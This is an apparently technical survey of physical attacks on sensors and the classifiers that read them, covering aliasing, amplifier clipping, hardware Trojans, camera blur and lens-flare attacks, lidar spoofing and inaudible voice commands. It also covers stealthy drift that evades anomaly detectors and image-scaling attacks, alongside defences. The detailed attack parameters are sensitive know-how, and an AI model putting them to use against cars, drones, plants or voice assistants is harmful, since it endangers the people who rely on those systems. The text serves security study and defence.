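The voltage from a transducer is usually weak, so an amplifier increases it. Attackers often inject high-frequency signals, which a filter after the amplifier should remove. But an imperfect amplifier can convert part of such a signal to a low frequency, which then passes through the filter as a genuine measurement.

An attacker can make an accelerometer report false motion by injecting a tone large enough for its amplifier to clip. An amplifier can't output more than its supply voltage allows, so it cuts off the peaks of a signal that is too large. Suppose the injected tone swings between −2 and +2, and the amplifier cuts off everything above +1 but nothing below zero. Clipping then shifts the tone's average from zero to about −0.22. The sensor's filter smooths away the fast swings and leaves a steady −0.22, which the accelerometer reports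 as constant acceleration.

Even without clipping, no amplifier is perfectly proportional. Its output follows a curve:

f′(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

The squared term creates the false signal. Suppose an attacker uses a recorded voice *r(t)* to vary the loudness of an ultrasonic tone of frequency *F*, so that *x = (1 + r(t)) cos(2πFt)*. Squaring *x* gives a very high-frequency part, which the filter removes, plus a slow part equal to ½ + r(t) + r(t)²/2. The microphone's output therefore contains *a₂r(t)*, a copy of the voice, although nobody in the room heard it. With a steady tone of amplitude *A*, the squared term gives a constant *a₂A²/2*, which in a temperature sensor looks like a different temperature.

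### Why a converter can record 47 kHz as 1 kHz

An analogue-to-digital converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores the results as numbers. If it samples too slowly for the signal, a fast wave produces the same numbers as a slow one, an effect called aliasing.

Take a converter that samples 48,000 times a second and a tone at 47 kHz. Sample number *n* falls at time *n*/48,000 seconds, so its value is:

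cos(2π · 47,000 · n/48,000) = cos(2πn − 2π · 1,000 · n/48,000) = cos(2π · 1,000 · n/48,000).

The term *2πn* is a whole number of turns, so it doesn't change the cosine, and a cosine is the same for an angle and its negative. The samples are therefore identical to those of a 1 kHz tone, and no later software can tell the two tones apart. In general, a tone of frequency *f* appears at |f − k·fₛ|, where *fₛ* is the sampling rate and *k* is *f/fₛ* rounded to the nearest whole number. Here *k* is 1, and |47 − 48| kHz is 1 kHz.

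The remedy has to come before the converter. A low-pass filter lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones, and a designer would set it to remove everything above half the sampling rate, here 24 kHz. An ideal filter would remove the 47 kHz tone completely, but real filters weaken signals gradually as the frequency rises. A common design, the Butterworth filter, passes this fraction of a signal's strength:

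1 / √(1 + (f/f_c)²ⁿ),

where *f_c* is the cutoff frequency and *n* grows with the complexity of the circuit. With a cutoff of 20 kHz, the simplest version (*n* = 1) still passes 39% of the 47 kHz tone. A version with *n* = 4 passes 3.3%, so an attacker needs a tone about 30 times stronger to get the same false reading as with no filter. The filter therefore raises the cost of the attack but doesn't rule it out.

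Trippel and colleagues found leaking filters in most of the accelerometers they tested. They bought two copies each of 20 models from five manufacturers and played tones from 2 to 30 kHz at them from a speaker 10 centimetres away. Most of the sensors sampled fewer than 1,500 times a second, so their filters should have removed everything above 750 Hz, far below the test tones. Fifteen of the 20 models nevertheless reported fluctuating acceleration while lying still. Thirteen models reported a constant shift, which indicates clipping.

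### Wires and power supplies

Any wire in a sensor can act as an antenna. It picks up radio waves best when its length is near a quarter of the wavelength, so a 10-centimetre wire is most sensitive at around 750 MHz. Attackers have used this effect on the wires that feed amplifiers and converters, and on the cables that carry a sensor's output. Interference on a digital cable corrupts bits, which a cryptographic check on the link can detect, but the check can't detect interference that enters while the signal is still analogue.

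A radio wave oscillates far too fast to pass for a measurement, so something in the circuit has to convert it into a slower signal. Amplifiers can do this in the ways described above. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that the diodes protecting a converter's input from static electricity can do it too. These diodes hold the voltage between zero and a maximum, so if a wave goes beyond one limit, they cut off part of it, which shifts its average.

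Attackers can also send interference along a cable into the power supply or the ground line. A sensor's internal parts respond to changes in their supply voltage, which shifts the sensor's output. Xiao and colleagues note that adding a second sensor doesn't help, because the interference reaches every sensor on the line.

### Jamming, crude spoofing and controlled spoofing

An attacker can jam a sensor, which makes its readings useless, or spoof it, which produces false readings that look genuine. Spoofing is crude when the attacker can't choose the false readings in detail, and controlled when the attacker can set their values over time.

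Jamming mostly takes power and a clear line of sight to the sensor. Any light sensor saturates if the light is strong enough, so the attacker needn't know the model. The result is also easy to notice, since the camera returns a white image instead of the road.

To crudely spoof a motion sensor, an attacker must know its resonant frequency. Trippel and colleagues played a tone at that frequency to a Fitbit fitness tracker for about 40 minutes, and it counted 2,100 steps while nobody walked. The tone needed no further shaping, because the tracker's software counts any suitable fluctuation as steps. The steps earned points in a rewards programme, so the attacker here would be a dishonest wearer.

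Controlled spoofing is harder, because an attacker who relies on a leaky filter has to match his tone to the converter's sampling rate. If the tone's frequency is an exact multiple of that rate, every sample falls at the same point in the wave's cycle, and the output stops fluctuating and holds a steady value that he can then adjust. He doesn't know which point is being sampled, though, so he needs some feedback from the sensor. He also loses control as the converter's timing drifts. Trippel and colleagues used this method to make accelerometers trace out the word "WALNUT". Control lasted only one or two seconds on digital models, whose timing was irregular, but tens of seconds on analogue models read by a more regular converter.

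A clipping amplifier makes the attacker's task easier because the average reading shifts with the loudness of the tone. He can control the reading through loudness alone, for as long as he likes, without knowing anything about the sampling. The researchers used this to control a toy car that was steered by tilting a phone. A sound file played on the phone's own speaker changed the accelerometer's readings, which made the car drive forwards, stop and reverse.

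These results came from an attacker who could study the sensor in advance. An attacker could learn the resonant frequency from a copy he buys, because both tested copies of every model behaved identically. The housing matters more than this need for advance study. One accelerometer model gave false readings of up to 1.9 g on its own (1 g is the pull of gravity), 2 g inside one Samsung phone and only 0.4 g inside another. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) argued in *Injected and Delivered* that earlier work had neglected drifting sample rates and other practical difficulties, and that few attacks had therefore controlled sensors inside real products.

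### Distance, equipment and prior knowledge

Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks on their range, the cost and portability of the equipment, and how much the attacker had to know about the sensor. They did so partly because researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack.

| Signal and target | Distance | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound at microphones | Up to about 20 m | Usually cheap equipment; no knowledge of the model |
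| Sound at motion sensors | Up to 7.7 m | The resonant frequency; usually a bulky audio amplifier |
| Laser at light sensors | Over 10 m | In some cases a hand-held device under $100; no knowledge of the model |
| Laser at microphones | Up to 25 m | Equipment for $1,000 to $5,000; a tripod at long range |
| Radio waves at wires and circuits | Generally short, 10 cm or less in many cases | The frequency to which the wires respond; equipment that often costs over $10,000 |
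| Interference along cables | Over 10 m in some cases | The frequency to which the circuit responds; a path through the power or ground line |

The best figures in a row often come from different experiments. A hand-held laser is cheap, and a laser can reach a distant sensor, but keeping the beam on a small, distant target usually takes a fixed mount. More power extends the range of any attack but makes the equipment larger and more expensive. Very loud ultrasound can also become audible because speakers and the air distort it. In 2020, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote that all publicly known attacks of this kind had taken place in laboratories.

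Some of these obstacles are temporary. Xiao and colleagues observe that many experimenters used general-purpose laboratory generators for signals that a phone could produce. For the car in the running example, light is the most worrying row of the table, because the attack needs no knowledge of the camera model and the lens has to face the road. But blinding a camera is jamming, and the table doesn't show that an attacker can turn "limit 50" into "limit 120". The next section covers whether a false measurement leads to a particular wrong label, which depends on the classifier.

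### Faults planted before the sensor is sold

The attacks described so far all depend on weaknesses that the manufacturer left by accident. Some sensors don't have these weaknesses, and in others they are too slight to exploit. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who plants the weakness deliberately. The attacker could be an insider at the design firm, a dishonest factory or a repair shop that replaces a part. Later, someone activates the hidden fault with light, sound or radio waves, without touching the device or its software.

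Engineers call such a planted fault a hardware Trojan. Most earlier Trojans were built into digital chips and triggered by a particular pattern of data or instructions. Wang and colleagues put theirs in analogue circuits common to most kinds of sensor. In the chain's notation, the attacker replaces the camera's function *s* with one that gives almost the same measurements when *z* is absent but very different ones when *z* is present.

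One type of sensor Trojan adds a small circuit that detects a signal of a particular strength or frequency and then switches the sensor's output to a preset value. In some versions, the signal has to last about four seconds, so that a brief factory test won't trigger the Trojan. The false output in these versions continues after the signal stops, until someone resets the sensor, so a security guard who hears or sees nothing unusual after the signal stops can't conclude that the attack is over.

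The other type has no separate trigger. The attacker strengthens a physical effect of the kind described above, for example by lowering the voltage at which an amplifier clips. In a temperature sensor, longer wires were enough. With 1-centimetre wires, radio waves shifted the reading by −2.2 to +5.6 °C. With 10-centimetre wires, the shift ranged from −11.6 to +27.1 °C, at 789 and 710 MHz. These frequencies are close to the 750 MHz that the quarter-wavelength rule predicts. An inspector who found the longer wires would have little reason to suspect an attack.

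The researchers tested the faults on 14 sensors, with between zero and fifteen added parts:

- The signal had the intended effect in 82% to 100% of trials, depending on the sensor. The lowest figure came from a light sensor whose casing weakened the laser.
- Without a signal, the altered sensors' readings differed from those of unaltered ones by less than 3% on average, within the normal error of commercial sensors.
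- Ultrasound of the same power silenced one microphone from 5.1 metres with the Trojan and from 0.5 metres without it.

They also recorded no accidental activations, but the tests were short. They monitored the light sensors for 72 hours and played ten hours of household audio to the microphones, while a sensor in a car may be in use for a decade. Most of the added circuits were prototypes on separate boards, although one microphone version fitted into an area of about 6 by 2 millimetres. The study shows that the faults work and are hard to notice in routine tests, but it gives no evidence that anyone has smuggled one through a real supply chain.

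How easily a buyer can detect a Trojan in a sensor depends on its type. Added circuits slightly change the sensor's electrical impedance, its resistance to alternating current, so a buyer can find them by comparing the sensor with a trusted one. A changed wire length is much harder to detect. A buyer could also test sensors with unusual sounds, lights and radio waves, but can't try every pattern for long enough to trigger a Trojan that responds only to a particular one.

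### Shielding and filtering

Shielding keeps the attacker's signal away from the sensor. Metal cases block radio waves, opaque covers block lasers, and foam absorbs sound. Foam takes up space that phones and watches don't have. Barua and Al Faruque note that a strong enough magnetic field can penetrate even a thick shield. A shield also can't block the kind of signal that the sensor measures without stopping the sensor from working, so an opaque cover can't protect a camera from lasers without also blocking its view.

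Designers can address the problem inside the sensor with better filters and amplifiers, but these changes have drawbacks. Trippel and colleagues list three ways to keep an accelerometer's resonant frequency out of the range that its filter only partly blocks. Designers can lower the filter's cutoff, but this also removes some genuine vibrations. They can use a steeper filter, but it needs many more components. They can stiffen the spring, which raises the resonant frequency but makes the sensor less sensitive. Preventing clipping requires a separate change, either an amplifier that tolerates larger signals or a filter in front of the amplifier.

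Filters can't remove a false signal that has the same frequency as the true one, so some researchers have tried to measure the attacker's signal separately and subtract it. Barua and Al Faruque object that the second detector is in a slightly different place and receives the signal at a different strength, so the subtraction leaves an error. Xiao and colleagues describe a more modest use of the idea, a dummy circuit that responds to interference but not to the quantity being measured. Any output from this circuit is a sign of attack, even if the true reading can't be recovered.

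### Sampling at unpredictable moments

An attacker who exploits aliasing relies on regular sampling. Trippel and colleagues removed that regularity by adding a random delay of up to one cycle of the resonant tone before each sample. The samples then fall at random points in the tone's cycle, as often above zero as below, so averaging several of them cancels most of the tone. True movements change much more slowly, so averaging preserves them.

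They also tried taking samples in pairs, half a cycle apart. If the tone adds *a* to one sample, it adds −*a* to the next, so the average of the two is the true acceleration. Both methods greatly weakened false signals on two analogue accelerometers.

Both methods need only a software update, but the software must control when the converter samples, and many digital sensors sample internally and don't allow this. Neither method works against clipping, which produces a constant shift that averaging can't remove. In the researchers' tests, 13 of 20 sensor models were vulnerable to clipping.

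### Challenging an active sensor's surroundings

An active sensor, such as a radar or an ultrasonic parking sensor, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, used this to test whether the returning signal is genuine. In their scheme, PyCRA, the sensor switches off its transmitter at random moments. If *A(t)* is the normal transmission, the sensor sends:

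B(t) = u(t) · A(t), where u(t) is 0 or 1.

When *u(t)* is 0, the sensor transmits nothing, so any signal it receives should come from someone else. An attacker who knows about the scheme will try to stop transmitting at the same moment, but the attacker's equipment takes time to react. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to fade. The sensor's own signal faded more slowly, over about 30 milliseconds, so PyCRA predicted that decay from a mathematical model and raised an alarm when the measurement differed too much from the prediction. Shoukry and colleagues also proposed transmitting a weak, noisy signal before each silence to make it harder for the attacker to detect when the silence begins.

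PyCRA works only if the attacker's delay is long enough to detect. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that the delay can be too short. They built PyCRA's check into a medical device that counts drops of fluid and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. A digital sensor measures the returning signal only when its converter takes a sample. If the attacker notices that the sensor has gone silent and stops transmitting before the next sample, the sensor records nothing wrong. Faster sampling gives the attacker less time, but he can buy faster equipment too. Barua and Al Faruque concluded in 2022 that no published defence protected active sensors in general.

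PyCRA can't protect the car's camera because the camera is passive. It measures light that is already there and has no transmission to switch off. Barua and Al Faruque suggest encrypting analogue signals before they reach the transducer, which they call the ultimate solution. That might work where the designer controls the source of the signal, but the designer can't encrypt the sunlight reflected by a road sign.

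Because redesigning sensors is slow, Xiao and colleagues ask manufacturers to at least list known out-of-band responses in the data sheets of existing sensors. Current tests rarely reveal these responses, because manufacturers check accuracy with signals inside the intended range and standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies. Engineers who choose a camera or microphone today may therefore have to test for unintended responses themselves.

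## When a false sensor reading is enough to mislead the classifier

A false signal harms the car only if the classifier mislabels the resulting input. A strong beam whitens the camera's image, but the software that processes the image determines whether the car then reads "limit 120", reads nothing or reports a fault.

### The reachable set

Suppose that the link works properly, so the classifier receives the built input *x* unchanged. Let *Z* be the set of signals that a particular attacker can send to the sensor, including no signal at all. The reachable set of a scene *w* contains every input that this attacker can cause:

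R(w) = { b(s(w, z)) : z ∈ Z }.

The threat exists if the classifier gives some input in *R(w)* a label that is wrong for *w*. For a targeted attack, it must give some input in *R(w)* the label the attacker wants. In both cases, the classifier should label the scene correctly without the attacker's signal, since otherwise it would make a mistake even without an attack.

Neither a weak sensor nor a fragile classifier is enough on its own to meet this condition. Radio waves may shift a thermometer's reading by 20 degrees, but this does no harm if the classifier still puts every shifted reading in the same class. Similarly, a laboratory search may find an adversarial example that brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour, thousands of times across the image. An attacker whose lamp brightens whole regions at once can't produce that pattern, so it lies outside *R(w)*.

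Some sensor failures erase the information any classifier would need to tell two scenes apart. If a beam can turn the photograph of either a "limit 50" sign or a "limit 120" sign completely white, the classifier can receive the same input from both. Any classifier that assigns a speed to the white photograph is wrong for at least one of the signs. More training can't fix this, so the designer has to add another output, such as "camera fault", or another source of information.

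Meeting the condition also guarantees only that a misleading signal exists. The attacker still has to find it, usually without seeing *x*, and send it accurately enough to work despite noise and movement. Experimenters therefore report success rates, which depend on the attacker's skill and equipment as well as on the system.

### An illustration with three sensors

In a hypothetical example, a factory classifier multiplies the readings of three sensors by the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, adds the results and outputs "normal" if the total is above a threshold. The total is currently 1.0 above the threshold, and this distance is called the margin.

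A tester who follows the bounded-perturbation model lets every reading change by up to 1. The total can then move by at most 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the label can't change and the classifier passes. A sensor-side attacker may reach only one sensor but change its reading by more:

| Falsified sensors | Change in each reading | Movement of the total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0.8 | Unchanged |
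| Second only | 3 | 1.5 | Flipped |
| First only | 3 | 0.6 | Unchanged |

To flip the label through one sensor, the attacker has to change the first reading by more than 5, the second by more than 2 or the third by more than 10. A designer who can shield only one sensor should therefore choose the second, even if the third is much easier to disturb. The direction of the change matters too. If interference can only raise the second reading, it pushes the total further above the threshold and can't flip the label, however strong it is.

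A neural network's response to one number depends on all the others, so it has no such short list of weights, and researchers have to search the reachable set by experiment.

### Sound that blurs a photograph

Many cameras contain motion sensors and a stabiliser, which shifts the lens or corrects the image to cancel shaking. If an attacker plays sound at a motion sensor's resonant frequency, the stabiliser corrects for movement that isn't happening and blurs an otherwise sharp photograph. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested whether such blur could make object detectors miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there.

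The attacker controls four numbers: false accelerations in three directions and a false rate of rotation. A false sideways acceleration smears the whole picture in one direction, while a false forward acceleration smears it outwards from the centre. A false rotation rate *ω* during an exposure of length *T* turns the picture by *ωT*. At 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the picture turns by 0.01 radians, which smears a detail 500 pixels from the centre of rotation by about 5 pixels. A colour photograph of 1,080 by 720 pixels contains over two million numbers, so an attacker with four controls can reach only a tiny part of the space searched in laboratory attacks.

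Ji and colleagues searched for the blur that best served each goal. To hide a car, for example, they looked for a mild blur that lowered the detector's confidence in the car, and they capped the false accelerations and rotation to reflect the limits of what the sound could cause. The search used the detector's labels and confidence scores but needed no knowledge of its internals.

In simulations with 400 driving photographs and five detectors, adding blur could hide every object tested. Making a detector report a chosen object that wasn't there was harder, because blur can only rearrange what is already in the picture. On one set of photographs, the attack made YOLO V5 report a nonexistent car in 90.5% of cases but a nonexistent stop sign in only 3%.

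They then mounted a phone in a car, placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from it and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. Attempts to hide an object succeeded in 98.3% of frames, attempts to create one in 43.7% and attempts to change an object's label in 43.1%. Each figure is an average over only four five-second videos, and the results varied widely. The researchers created a bus in 75.7% of frames in one video but a truck in 17.1% in another. The attacker also needed a clear photograph of each scene beforehand to compute the sound. The researchers didn't test cameras built into self-driving cars.

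Later work has paid more attention to which blurs are physically possible. *TPatch* (2024), which combines a printed patch with a sound that triggers it, notes that real sound may be unable to produce a blur designed on a computer. Its method therefore estimates some of the physically possible blurs before designing the attack, starting from sounds that are easy to play.

According to *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), stabilisers that move the lens typically can't shift the picture by more than 1% to 3% of its width. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, that is 19 to 58 pixels. A vibrating lens slows down before it changes direction, so over whole cycles it spends about 29% of its time in the outermost tenth of its range. The blur therefore gives an object in the photograph a double edge, whereas steady movement would smear it evenly. If an attacker optimises for the wrong kind of blur, the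 real photograph may not fool the detector.

### Light projected into a lens

*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) used lens flare to lay a pattern over a road sign in a camera's image. Some of the light that enters a lens bounces between its glass elements and lands elsewhere in the image as a faint patch called a ghost. A projector pointed at the camera from off to one side could therefore place a ghost containing the pattern over the sign. Without the ghost, the projector would have to stand in front of the sign.

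Optics limits which patterns are possible. A projector can only add light, so the attacker can't darken a chosen pixel. But he can darken the rest of the photograph, because a camera with automatic exposure compensates for bright light. If *I* is the projector's light at the lens and *I₀* is the light from the surroundings, everything else dims to *I₀/(I + I₀)* of its normal brightness. Man and colleagues recommend that the projector supply 4/3 as much light as the surroundings, which dims the sign to about 43%. The pattern also becomes coarser with distance, because the lens catches a smaller part of the projected picture. Their patterns had 32 by 32 blocks at one metre but 2 by 2 at five metres.

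Man and colleagues compared two attackers, both of whom could study a camera of the same type as the target's. One knew nothing about the classifier, which recognised eight traffic signs, so he projected a shrunken picture of the sign he wanted it to report. When the researchers added such pictures to image files, the classifier gave the wanted label in 98% of cases at the one-metre resolution. With a real projector and a blank background, the figure was 41% at one metre and 10% at five. With a real sign in the background, it was 33% at one metre and zero at five, because the classifier still received part of the true sign.

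The other attacker knew the classifier completely. He searched for the pattern most likely to produce the wanted label, using a model of how the projector and camera distort light and penalizing patterns that required negative light. In simulation, he could create any of the signs with as few as 2 by 2 blocks. With a real projector, his success fell only slightly with distance, so knowing the classifier offset most of the loss that distance caused without that knowledge.

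Outdoors, the researchers put the camera on the bonnet of a car near a stop sign, with the projector about four metres away. Attempts to make the classifier mistake one sign for another succeeded in 51% of cases at dusk and 42.9% at night, and the change from "stop" to "yield" worked every time. At noon, when the daylight was ten times as strong as at dusk, every attempt failed. If the car were moving, the attacker would also have to keep the ghost aligned with the sign.

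The range of inputs an attacker can produce matters most for targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen label. In simulated attacks on an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, a single block of colour caused a wrong label in half of all cases, and a 3 by 3 grid of blocks did so in all of them. To get a chosen label reliably, the attacker needed a grid of about 15 by 15 blocks, and success dropped sharply at 10 by 10.

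Many cameras read a picture row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice produces stripes in the image. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) lit objects with such a lamp and obtained the label they wanted in up to 84% of cases. The classifiers in these light experiments are now old, so the success rates are out of date, but the optical limits still apply.

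*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) showed that carefully tuned electromagnetic signals can add rainbow-like strips to photographs taken with a common type of image sensor, which earlier researchers had found difficult to manipulate at the level of pixels. It also tested how the strips affect several object detectors.

### Sound that turns a drone's camera

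*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to move a whole camera. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to hold the camera steady. When sound makes the gyroscope report a false rotation, the gimbal turns the camera to compensate. The attack targets a tracker, a program that follows one chosen person or vehicle from frame to frame. The tracker's output is wrong when it starts following a different person or vehicle.

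Sound moves a gimbal well in only some directions, so an attacker can produce only a narrow range of camera movements. On one commercial drone, sound could turn the camera sideways at up to 2.35 radians per second but tilt it up or down at only 0.27. At 30 frames per second, the sideways swing shifts the view by about 4.5 degrees between frames. The decoy, the person the attacker wants the drone to follow instead, must therefore stand close to the true target and in line with the swing. At 60 frames per second, each shift is half as large, and the attack succeeded less often.

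Four times a second, the attack software computed the swing that would bring the tracker's box closest to the decoy on average, across several guesses about how everyone would move. The attacker didn't know which tracker the drone used, so the software used a substitute. The attacker still had to guess the general type correctly, because a substitute that relied mainly on motion worked poorly against a tracker that relied mainly on appearance, and vice versa.

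In simulations with five trackers and two gimbals, the tracker switched from the target to the decoy (both people or both vehicles) in 75% of trials and lost both in another 18.6%. Trackers designed to be robust did no better. One designed to ignore distracting objects switched in over 90% of trials, apparently because it kept following something when a simpler tracker would have lost its target.

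Li and colleagues report that 95.5% of their physical trials ended in a switch or a loss, but most of those trials were bench tests. Against the built-in tracker of a hovering commercial drone, the attack caused a switch in 60% of trials and a loss in another 20%. In those flights, the sound source was attached to the gimbal. The contactless bench tests used a speaker about 10 centimetres away. The attacker needed no inside knowledge of the tracker but had to get very close to the drone or plant a device on it.

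### Lidar at driving speed

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away, since light covers the 60 metres there and back in that time. The echoes form a cloud of points, which a detector searches for cars and pedestrians. An attacker who fires a laser at the lidar can add false points or replace true ones.

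Adding false points to the sensor data didn't automatically fool the detector. Researchers had already moved such points around at will, but a 2019 study found that machine-learned object detection made spoofing difficult, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). A handful of false points didn't look enough like a car.

Before 2025, physical tests used lidars that were stationary or moving at no more than about 5 km/h relative to the attacker, at distances of up to 15 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) aimed a spoofing device from the roadside at a lidar on a real car that approached from 110 metres away at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood beside the lane. Aiming was the main difficulty, because at 100 metres a one-degree error misses by 1.7 metres.

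Attackers hid a pedestrian by flooding the lidar with strong pulses, which it registered in place of the true echoes. They optimised the aim and firing rate of the pulses and needed no information about the detector. The detector missed the pedestrian reliably only when about 95% of his lidar points were gone.

Some newer lidars resist this attack with pulse fingerprinting. They fire pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject echoes whose gap doesn't match. Sato and colleagues reasoned that a fast enough stream of pulses would sometimes match by chance. If the lidar tolerates an error of *T₁* in the gap and the attacker's pulses arrive *T₂* apart, the chance of a match is roughly *T₁/T₂*, capped at 1. Firing faster raises this chance but overheats and weakens the laser. The earlier flooding attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with fingerprinting.

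The researchers avoided the heat problem by firing at the highest rate only while the lidar was scanning the pedestrian, which required knowing roughly when that scan would happen. In static tests, they removed at least 96% of the points across a 20-degree angle on both lidars. On one of them, the figure fell to 38% at 60 degrees, so an attacker can hide a person but not the whole road.

The table gives their results at 60 km/h. It also shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian without any attack, calculated from their detection rates.

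| Distance from car to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack succeeded | Livox Horizon: missed without attack | Hesai AT128, with fingerprinting: attack succeeded | Hesai AT128: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |

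The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack works at driving speed, including near 20 metres, the distance a car needs to brake from 60 km/h. The AT128 results are weaker than they look because, at 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 50% of cases both with and without the attack. The attack made a clear difference only at distances of about 30 metres or more.

Sato and colleagues also created a false wall in front of the car. This requires knowing exactly where the lidar will fire next, so they used an older lidar with a predictable pattern. Many newer lidars vary their timing, which defeats the method. In a separate test with an automatically controlled car moving at 5 km/h, the flooding attack hid an inflatable car from a program that groups nearby points by simple geometry, not with a learned classifier. Hiding an object this way doesn't depend on weaknesses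 peculiar to neural networks, because nearly all the points that would reveal the object are gone.

The flooding leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, which Sato and colleagues expect software to detect without much difficulty. A journal version of their study, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers detection. Other attackers may not use lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference that disturbs a lidar's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts. Checking the timing of laser pulses doesn't protect the monitoring sensors or the beam-steering parts.

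Attackers can also choose where to spoof. Some self-driving cars work out their position by matching lidar scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for finding where this matching is most vulnerable, and used it to mislead a lidar-equipped robot about its position during a long drive. Choosing the most vulnerable place corresponds to attacking the sensor with a weight of 0.5 in the three-sensor illustration.

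According to Zhang and colleagues, when a car combines lidar with other kinds of sensor, an attack that hides an object from the lidar can make the combined system miss it only if the lidar dominates the combination and the attacker keeps up the spoofing almost without interruption.

### Voice commands that nobody spoke

Voice assistants use a speech recogniser, a classifier whose labels are words or commands. As the previous section explained, an attacker can use ultrasound or a laser to make a microphone in a silent room record a voice saying "open the door". The recogniser transcribes the recording correctly, but its label is wrong for the scene because the correct label for a silent room is "no command".

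The attacker needs only a recording that the recogniser can understand, not an adversarial pattern or any knowledge of the recogniser. The recogniser's robustness helps him, because a program built to understand many voices in noisy rooms can also understand a poor recording.

The microphone limits how clear the recording can be. With ultrasound, its squared response produces the voice signal *r* and an unwanted term, *r²/2*. If the voice signal peaks at 0.4, the unwanted term reaches 0.08, or 20% of the voice. At a peak of 0.1, the unwanted term is only 5% of the voice, but the voice is a quarter as strong. The attacker can compensate with more power until the ultrasound becomes audible.

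Researchers have measured these attacks less carefully than attacks on cameras. In 2020, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen observed that most studies of out-of-band attacks had judged success qualitatively, for instance by whether the device carried out an action. They describe a way to measure how faithfully an attacker can reproduce a chosen waveform inside the device. This measure shows which signals an attacker can produce regardless of the recogniser, so it would stay useful when the recogniser changes. Real attackers can often use cruder feedback. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers commonly judge success from indicator lights or the system's behaviour, and many voice assistants light up when they hear a command.

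### Industrial plants with many sensors

A water-treatment works or chemical plant has many sensors, and an attacker may have access to only a few. Software called an anomaly detector often monitors the readings and labels them "normal" or "abnormal". The attacker wants to disrupt the plant while the label stays "normal".

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, replayed recordings of normal operation to the plant's operators while the machines were failing. An attacker who falsifies only a few sensors can't replace all the readings this way. The detector still receives true readings from the other sensors, and physical laws connect them to the false ones. For example, if water is flowing into a tank and none is flowing out, the level has to rise, so a false level reading that stays constant would contradict the flow readings.

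*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes how an attacker can evade detection by changing a sensor's value gradually over hours, so that each reading looks normal to a detector that ignores earlier readings.

To find such attacks before an intruder does, researchers trained a program by trial and error in a simulated plant. They rewarded it for disrupting the process undetected and required its attacks to be physically plausible. They then repeatedly retrained a detector on the attacks the program found. In tests based on a chemical process and a water-treatment plant, this method substantially improved the detection of new attacks. However, the program could practise without limit, which a real intruder usually can't.

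A made-up example shows why the number of sensors matters. A detector predicts a tank's level each minute from the previous reported level and the flow meters, and raises an alarm if the new reading differs from the prediction by more than 0.5 litres. An attacker who controls only the level sensor makes it under-report by a further 0.4 litres every minute. Each reading passes the check, but after five hours the tank holds 120 litres more than the sensor reports and may overflow.

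A better detector would add up the flows over the five hours and detect the missing 120 litres. But if the attacker also controls the inflow meter, he can lower its reading by 0.4 litres per minute so that the false flows match the false level. No detector that relies on these readings alone can catch this, however well it is trained. A float switch near the top of the tank could, if the attacker can't reach it.

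## Attacks on the software and links between sensor and classifier

An attacker who interferes with the software or links between a camera and a classifier can change what the classifier receives, even if the camera photographed a "limit 50" sign correctly. The attacker changes the data directly and so doesn't need a projector or a loudspeaker. Anyone who can submit an image may be able to exploit a flaw in the software, while an attacker on a link first has to get into the network. The architecture model in the next section also assigns some threats to connectors.

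### How shrinking an image can replace it

Nearest-neighbour scaling is the simplest way to shrink a photograph to the size a classifier accepts. To reduce an image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100, it copies one pixel from each 10-by-10 block and ignores the rest, so it uses only 1% of the original pixels. An attacker who overwrites those pixels controls the entire small image while leaving 99% of the large one unchanged.

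Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, turned this into a general attack. Let *S* be the harmless picture that people should see, *T* the small picture that the classifier should receive, and Δ the change to *S*. The attacker looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

In the bounded-perturbation model, ε limits the change to the classifier's input, but here it limits how far the shrunken picture may differ from *T*. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, because *T* can be an ordinary photograph of a wolf, which any good classifier will label "wolf".

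The attacker needs to know which method the system uses to scale images and what size it scales them to, but can find both by trial. Xiao, Chen and colleagues sent test pictures to four commercial image-recognition services. Each picture hid four animals, each of which appeared only under one combination of method and size, so 150 pictures covered every combination they considered. They then made 935 pictures of other things that all shrank to the same image of a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled all of them "sheep" or "goat". Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

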